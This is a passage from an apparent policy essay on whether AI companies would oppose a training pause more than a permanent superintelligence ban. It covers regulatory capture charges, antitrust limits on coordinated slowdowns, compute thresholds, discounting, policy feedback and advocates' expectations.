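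The dispute over open models began before the September essay. In July, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump on technology, accused Anthropic of trying to suppress open models because it "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to claims that Chinese open models depended on stolen intellectual property, and he pointed out that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on one of those models, Kimi K2.5. A rule against such models would therefore hurt some American developers as well as Chinese ones.

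### Would a halt protect the leader's lead?

Some critics say a halt would keep the leading developers in front, while others fear it would let their rivals catch up. Either could be right, depending on the terms of the halt. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival and both advance at the same speed whenever they are free to work.

| Terms of a two-year halt | Result after two years |
|---|---|
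| Every developer stops where it is | Leader still six months ahead |
| No developer may go beyond the leader's present level | Level, after the follower catches up in the first six months |
| Only the leader stops | Follower 18 months ahead |

A leading company gains most from a halt that makes everyone stop where they are. A cap on capability restricts the leader first and lets other companies catch up until they reach the cap. Lawmakers usually write caps because they are easier to define, but the effect depends on where the cap is set. The leading companies have already passed the threshold in Sanders's bill, so its pause would stop them all at once and preserve much of their advantage over one another. Smaller developers could still train models up to the threshold.

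A leading company's advantage could shrink even if everyone stops, because researchers might take what they know to other employers and a follower can learn a good deal by studying the leader's products. The leader therefore also has reason to want strict enforcement against its rivals. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically", a position that also suits the leading company.

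Companies behind the leader could still benefit from a halt that kept the ranking as it is. If AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, as Amodei believes, the company with the best model improves fastest and its lead keeps growing. A company that is six months behind and expects to fall two years behind might prefer that everyone stop now. That could be why Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Zuckerberg, who opposes a common slowdown, may be more confident that Meta can catch up.

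### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they stood to make money when the legal stores had to shut. The two groups didn't have to cooperate or even like each other.

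In the AI debate, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be leading developers with models already on sale. Some people belong to both groups. Amodei, for example, has warned about dangerous AI for years and runs a company that could profit from some of the rules he recommends.

In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, bootleggers gained from bans on Sunday liquor sales because the bans sent them customers. A law that actually stopped people drinking on Sundays would have ruined them. Similarly, AI developers could gain from a halt on new training if they could keep selling their existing models, but not if the halt also withdrew those models. The theory predicts that they would support a halt that spared existing models and oppose one that didn't, whatever their executives believe about the danger.

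### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape rules for their own benefit. Sacks alleged it within about a day of Amodei's September essay. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier. The easiest way not to build superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it". But he rejected their requests to government, Constantin reported. He told them to stop pretending that the country must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

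In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, which ifeng summarized in Chinese, Sacks described the industry as a duopoly of the two companies. He said companies have a basic duty to make safe products and should not offer to do so in exchange for exemptions from antitrust or liability law. He would accept narrow standards for transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he also thought that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and someone who sees little danger has no reason to accept less competition for the sake of safety.

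Ferguson made the argument about rivals' costs the next day. He said companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He added that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", but stressed that this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

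Critics with very different politics agree. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) repeated Sacks's remark about a cartel to its conservative readers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the left-leaning Washington Monthly, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for AI safety laws that would not shield the leading companies from competition.

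The leading companies say that a firm that slows down alone only loses its place. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* makes a more democratic argument, that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

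The argument for a halt that binds everyone is stronger when the halt is long. A developer with a six-month lead could stop alone for three months and still be ahead, but it would lose that lead if it stopped alone for two years. If OpenAI and Anthropic are a duopoly, they could slow down together until a third company caught up, but they would have to trust each other.

Dave Karpf, another critic, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race". In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also thought Amodei was wrong to compare outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

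Some evidence doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture, which Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic had faced for supporting regulation. The company agreed to admit evaluators before any rival had to, and it has delayed training and releases at its own expense. The testing law Amodei proposed in June would apply only to models above a computing threshold, so it would exempt most small companies but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. He also wanted safeguards against favoritism in the government's decisions to block a model.

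The critics are probably right that a coordinated slowdown could help the leading developers, but the danger is still real, just as the ozone hole was real even though DuPont hoped to profit from its substitutes. Lawmakers can judge a proposal partly by its terms. They would have reason to suspect an approval board run by the leading developers, or a fixed fee that only those developers could afford. A halt with a clear end date and independent inspectors would be harder to use against newcomers.

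A person can distrust the companies' motives and still want a binding law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, reached a different conclusion than Sacks did. She too wants AI companies to face liability for unsafe products, but she called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

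### Can competitors legally agree to stop?

If OpenAI and Anthropic took Sacks's advice and agreed not to build superintelligence, someone could sue them for it. Users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users say a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), published nine days after Amodei's essay. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives' praise for the essay may not be enough proof.

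Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that no justification can make them lawful. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

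The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examined a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until the first developer has dealt with the problem. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and highest if the companies formally agree to stop. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still reduce its competitors' output.

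Companies would need firm commitments, inspections and penalties to keep one another from cheating on a pause. These measures would also make the pause easier to attack in court, because a plaintiff could present each one as evidence that the companies had agreed to limit output.

Safety may not be a valid defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that their association should be free to forbid competitive bidding because it would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most potential victims would be neither buyers nor sellers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it could owe three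 times the harm it caused. In the two-firm game, an expected legal cost of more than 1 would exceed each firm's gain from halting together.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to delay better models would limit technical development almost by definition. Companies can defend such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit and restricts competition no more than necessary. They might argue that safer AI is progress, but they would have to persuade regulators that a joint delay was necessary to achieve it.

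Fear of antitrust law may also discourage milder kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that it could deter joint safety testing and information sharing even where these were plainly beneficial. His March 2026 Lawfare article quotes Anthropic asking for "clarity on antitrust regulation", so the company raised the issue months before Amodei's essay.

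American officials have shown some interest in clearer antitrust rules but little in an exemption. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the United States to be an AI "giant" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. His department and the FTC have asked for public comment on new guidance for competitors that work together. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants the agencies to presume that reasonably limited joint AI research and testing helps competition. That presumption would protect shared safety tests much more clearly than it would protect an agreement to stop training.

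AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is business slang for anything that keeps competitors out.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, so it would not have prevented the case brought by users in Florida and California.

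One expert in the Chamber's group preferred direct regulation because the leading developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at a given capability threshold would also largely solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors. Such a law would make Meta stop too, whereas an antitrust exemption would only allow a halt by companies that already wanted one.

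## Could a permanent ban meet less opposition than a pause?

A company could reasonably fight a pause harder than a permanent ban if the ban didn't affect its present products and the company expected no profit from superintelligence for many years. Lenders, neoclouds and businesses that use AI might oppose a pause more for these reasons. Frontier developers probably wouldn't, because they expect to build very powerful systems soon and can't be sure which systems a court would decide the ban covers. A ban might be easier to keep in place than a pause, but Congress would have to pass it first.

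### Can a law draw the line far above today's systems?

A ban with a much higher threshold than Sanders's pause would stop nothing at first. Developers could release several more generations of models, and Nvidia could keep selling them chips. In the earlier example, such a ban cost a company slightly less than a broad two-year pause.

People who want limits disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify a limit on the computing used in training. The lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The highest, 10²⁷, appears in plans by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Both plans would also require licensing or monitoring above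 10²⁵ operations, where Sanders's pause begins.

MIRI's low limit on training weakens the idea that a ban could spare current work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let people keep using existing AI but forbid new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times the proposed computing limit. The paper argues that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. A ban based on this reasoning would stop as much work as a pause, possibly for decades.

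Legislators would also have to keep lowering a high limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a developer could match a present-day 10²⁷-operation model with 10²⁵ operations. MIRI would try to prevent this by restricting research on AI algorithms, but that restriction would affect developers immediately.

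Congress could instead define superintelligence by what a system can do. But the summary that Sanders and Casar released in September includes systems that can "easily be modified" to match human performance. Developers often improve a finished model by training it a little more or connecting it to new tools, and someone might find a better way to prompt it. A company would therefore have to predict what other people could later get its product to do.

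Even slight doubt about which systems a narrow ban covers can cancel its advantage over a pause. With the earlier figures, the ban costs the company less than a broad two-year pause only if the company sees less than a 2% chance that a court would extend the ban to current systems. For a five-year pause, the threshold is about 31%.

Legislators could reduce the doubt by dropping the phrase or listing permitted models by name, but either change might lose them votes. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that a majority for a pause would have to include people worried about jobs, the environment and concentrated wealth. These groups are larger than the one worried about catastrophe, so they would decide the details. A ban would probably need many of the same votes, but one that spared both data centers and chatbots would offer little to people who dislike them.

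Waiting makes a narrow ban harder to write. Scher and colleagues point out that if developers have already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, or one that can automate much of AI research, governments must control its use as well as the training of new systems. When asked about GPT-4, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, said that it did not consider then-current models an existential threat. By September 2026, however, Amodei was describing AI that did more and more of the work of building its successors. A ban passed in 2028 might therefore have to cover products that could have been left out in 2024.

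### Do companies care about losses that are years away?

Executives often care too much about the next few quarters. In a 2005 survey of about 400 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 78% said they would give up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Such an executive might fight a pause that would hurt next year's results, but let a successor deal with a ban on future systems.

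Even without this bias, discounting reduces the present value of distant losses. At a rate of 12%, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth 30 cents today, and at 25% it is worth 8 cents. A bank whose loan will be repaid in five years loses nothing if a law forbids a product that would have taken ten years to build, but it could lose a great deal if a pause left the data center securing its loan unused.

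A listed company can't ignore the distant future so easily. Its shares fall as soon as investors expect a loss, and its executives usually own some of them. Most of Anthropic's valuation depends on growth, so its investors are willing to pay for profits that are years away.

The leading developers also behave as if superintelligence were less than ten years away. A company that expects profits from it in three years would value each dollar of those profits at about 70 cents today. A ban would therefore cost the industry more as superintelligence got closer. It would meet the least resistance while superintelligence still seemed remote, but the public would then have little reason to demand it.

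In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with future dangers. Tobacco companies, by contrast, called for more research from 1953 onward into the harm their products were already doing. If Kayser-Bril is right, an AI company might welcome a debate about a distant ban because the debate would distract legislators from rules for current products.

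However, it is easier to talk about a distant danger than to support a law against it. If developers had almost nothing to lose from a ban, at least one of them would probably have endorsed it for the good publicity. None has, and Amodei, who accepts more limits than most of his rivals, has rejected it. Either the companies expect the forbidden systems to be valuable soon, or they don't trust the law to stay narrow. Short horizons are therefore a better reason to expect a reversal among lenders and neoclouds than among frontier developers.

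### Would the opposition outlast the law?

A law can change the politics that follow it, which political scientists call policy feedback. In a 1935 study of American tariffs, E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Companies that gain from a law have more money to defend it, while those that lose from it adapt, run out of money or close. A law that passed by a single vote can therefore become harder to repeal over time.

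A developer can keep fighting a pause because it still has its researchers and chips, and it can pay lobbyists with revenue from existing models. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* warns supporters that they must also prevent governments from lifting a pause too soon.

A lasting ban could scatter these resources. Investors would put their money elsewhere, researchers would take other jobs, and after some years a company might need a long time to start again. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a company that can resume work at once, but rebuilding takes five years. At a 12% discount rate, repealing the ban would be worth about 55, before the cost of rebuilding. Ending a two-year pause on its first day would be worth only 21.

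The company might still put more effort into ending the pause than into repealing a ban. A campaign that made an immediate end to the pause 30 percentage points more likely would be worth about 6. A similar campaign might make repeal of a well-established ban only five points more likely, which would be worth less than 3. A fixed end date, which Sanders's pause lacks, would reduce the incentive to fight a pause, because halfway through the two years the company would have only about 11 left to gain.

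In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared laws that lasted with laws that didn't. After Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, carriers reorganized their routes around large hubs and new airlines entered the market. Restoring the old rules would have hurt companies that had invested under the new ones. In 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the change created no comparable group of companies with a reason to stop the breaks from returning. Later Congresses brought many back.

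A superintelligence ban could create defenders too. A software company built on permitted models might fear a far more capable system that would make its product worthless. Like DuPont with its CFC substitutes, it would profit from the absence of a competing technology. Auditors and makers of chip-monitoring equipment would also lose business if Congress repealed the ban.

A ban that is harmless to the industry when it passes cannot easily break up the industry's lobby afterwards. If the ban spares current products, OpenAI and Nvidia remain rich, with thousands of skilled people and huge data centers working just below the ban's limit. They could then spend years lobbying to raise that limit. A ban broad enough to disperse those people and chips would face the industry's full opposition before it passed.

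The American ban on alcohol shows that an industry can survive a law meant to be permanent. National Prohibition began in 1920 under a constitutional amendment, which is far harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Some large brewers stayed in business by selling soft drinks, ice cream and malt syrup, and were ready to make beer again when repeal came in 1933. Some main donors to the repeal campaign were wealthy people who hoped alcohol taxes would replace taxes on their incomes. The lobby against a ban on superintelligence could likewise gain members who never meant to build it, such as a government seeking military power.

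Investors might also keep funding superintelligence by moving their money abroad. Leicht expects that after a halt in the United States alone, money, chips and researchers would regroup abroad, out of reach of American voters. Lobbying in the United States might then decline even though the danger that motivated the law remained.

Several supporters of a ban would still leave investors some hope that it would be lifted. MIRI's proposed agreement would end once researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and governments had met other conditions. Miotti calls a global ban a precondition for any plan to build superintelligence safely, and is unsure whether such a plan should follow. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who backed Sanders's bill, said a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'*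 (2026). The more plausible a reversal is, the more reason investors have to keep a team together and wait.

The main difficulty is that a ban would face its strongest opposition before any of this feedback could begin, when companies would still have all their money and know what was coming. A company that expects a ban to destroy its influence has one good chance to stop it, whereas a company facing a pause can try again next year. Policy feedback could therefore make a ban more durable once it was law but also intensify the fight over passing it.

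### What could make either measure easier to accept?

An exemption for existing models would reduce opposition from the businesses that use them and from the neoclouds and lenders that depend on income from renting out chips. It would reduce opposition less among frontier developers, whose share prices depend on growth. The risk is that people could use existing models to speed up AI research, or discover that the models were more capable than anyone had thought.

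Checking that exempt data centers were not secretly training new models would also create opponents. MIRI wants inspectors to have continuous access at first, and would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could affect universities and medium-sized companies that have no interest in superintelligence.

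Narrow exemptions would help companies that build AI for one purpose. MIRI's agreement, for example, would protect work on self-driving cars. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an older debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. There was some agreement among them that smaller models should stay legal or go through an agency like the one that approves drugs. Such exemptions give developers a reason to present general research as something narrower. To address this, MIRI would have inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, which would slow down honest companies too.

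Compensation would mainly reduce opposition from shareholders and lenders, and it would be far more expensive for a ban than for a pause. If superintelligence accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's valuation, fully compensating that company alone would cost $300 billion. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate their chances of building it, and a promise of payment might encourage investors to fund more of the work the government wanted to stop. Paying AI shareholders would also be unpopular with some of a ban's supporters. In June, Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund, Fortune reported.

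Emergency loans would be a cheaper way to soften a short pause. The neocloud in the earlier example would go bankrupt within months if it lost the customers for a third of its chips, but a loan of about $1 billion would keep it solvent for two years. The government could get the money back if demand returned. It would have to decide which borrowers deserved help, since some would have failed without a pause.

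A government could also promise to rent idle chips, perhaps for medical or safety research. This would please neoclouds, their lenders, and cloud companies with unwanted capacity. Nvidia would gain little unless the government also wanted new chips. Taking on one-third of Anthropic's average annual commitments for 2028 to 2030 would cost the government almost $39 billion a year.

Guaranteed demand also creates a safety risk, because it keeps the data centers ready for use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its chips could break an agreement quickly, while one that had dismantled its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would accept this risk so that people could keep using current AI. A program that paid for unused chips would also preserve the companies most likely to campaign for an end to the limits.

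Phasing in a measure would help companies with long contracts or new data centers under construction. MIRI suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building between governments, then adding costlier restrictions as political support grows. But a delay would also give developers time to rush large training runs before the deadline. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, a two-year delay would also let a developer reach a given capability with a ninth of the computing power.

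Frontier developers' main objection to a pause is that Chinese companies would overtake them, so what matters most to them is that limits apply equally to foreign rivals. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a halt in the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a halt by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. The agreement they proposed would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Companies would risk exposing trade secrets, and the United States would give up its lead.

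Export controls are a substitute for a treaty, but they turn chipmakers into opponents. The data center bill would block sales of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect people from AI, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary. Leicht doubts that controls would work for long, because supply chains can move and one uncooperative country could attract the whole industry.

Applying the limit equally to all developers would reduce opposition to a pause more than opposition to a ban, because a ban would also take away the market. Exempting current products matters more for a ban, because developers have little reason to tolerate a ban they fear will spread to everything they sell. A pause is therefore most likely to provoke more opposition than a ban if it is national and has no exemptions, and least likely to do so if it is worldwide and leaves existing models on sale.

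### What do advocates expect from the industry?

ControlAI expects companies to oppose a ban. Miotti wrote that they would lobby harder as they got closer to superintelligence, and that more money for ControlAI would not change this much. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say ControlAI could achieve an international ban by explaining the danger to lawmakers and the public. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026).

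Online commenters on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* questioned both the plan's odds and its view of politics. One pointed out that a footnote says the probabilities behind the 10% estimate come "mostly by gut feeling". Another argued that the obstacle is a conflict of interests, which better information would not remove. Briefings can persuade a legislator who has never thought about superintelligence, but they would not reduce Nvidia's losses from a ban.

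PauseAI expected much less opposition from companies. It argued that a pause would not regulate products people already use and that few companies would be able to lobby against it. It also thought regulation could benefit companies in the long run by holding back competitors. The claim about lobbying now looks wrong, given how many lobbyists the large AI companies employ. PauseAI may still be right that exempting existing products would keep many of their users from opposing a pause.

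MIRI accepts that its agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Its researchers think political leaders have not acted because they are not worried enough, and would act if they understood the danger. A government that believed it faced extinction would probably overrule its chipmakers, but legislators who put the risk of extinction at 1% might listen to them.

The forum post *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* argues that "Stop AI" is easier to win than detailed regulation because people can understand it and don't have to trust experts to get the details right. It predicts only a narrow interval between the public being too calm to support serious limits and being so frightened that destroying advanced chips seems moderate. If that is correct, the industry's preference between a ban and a pause may matter little, because by the time either could pass, voters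 would care more about their own safety than about investors' losses.

Commenters on the post were less sure. One thought the incentives of profit and military advantage were too large for public disapproval to overcome. Another doubted that politicians would remove what seemed the only healthy, growing part of the economy. A supporter replied that most politicians don't want to risk extinction either, but need to know voters will back them before they say so.

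Leicht expects moderate politicians to do the opposite and condemn a pause to show that they are not against technology. Some Democrats did this within hours of the data center bill's introduction, calling the bill "idiocy" and "China First". He thinks an extreme proposal helps a milder one only if moderates share its aims, and he saw no moderates offering a gentler pause. Amodei's September essay has since offered them one, although he calls it pacing.
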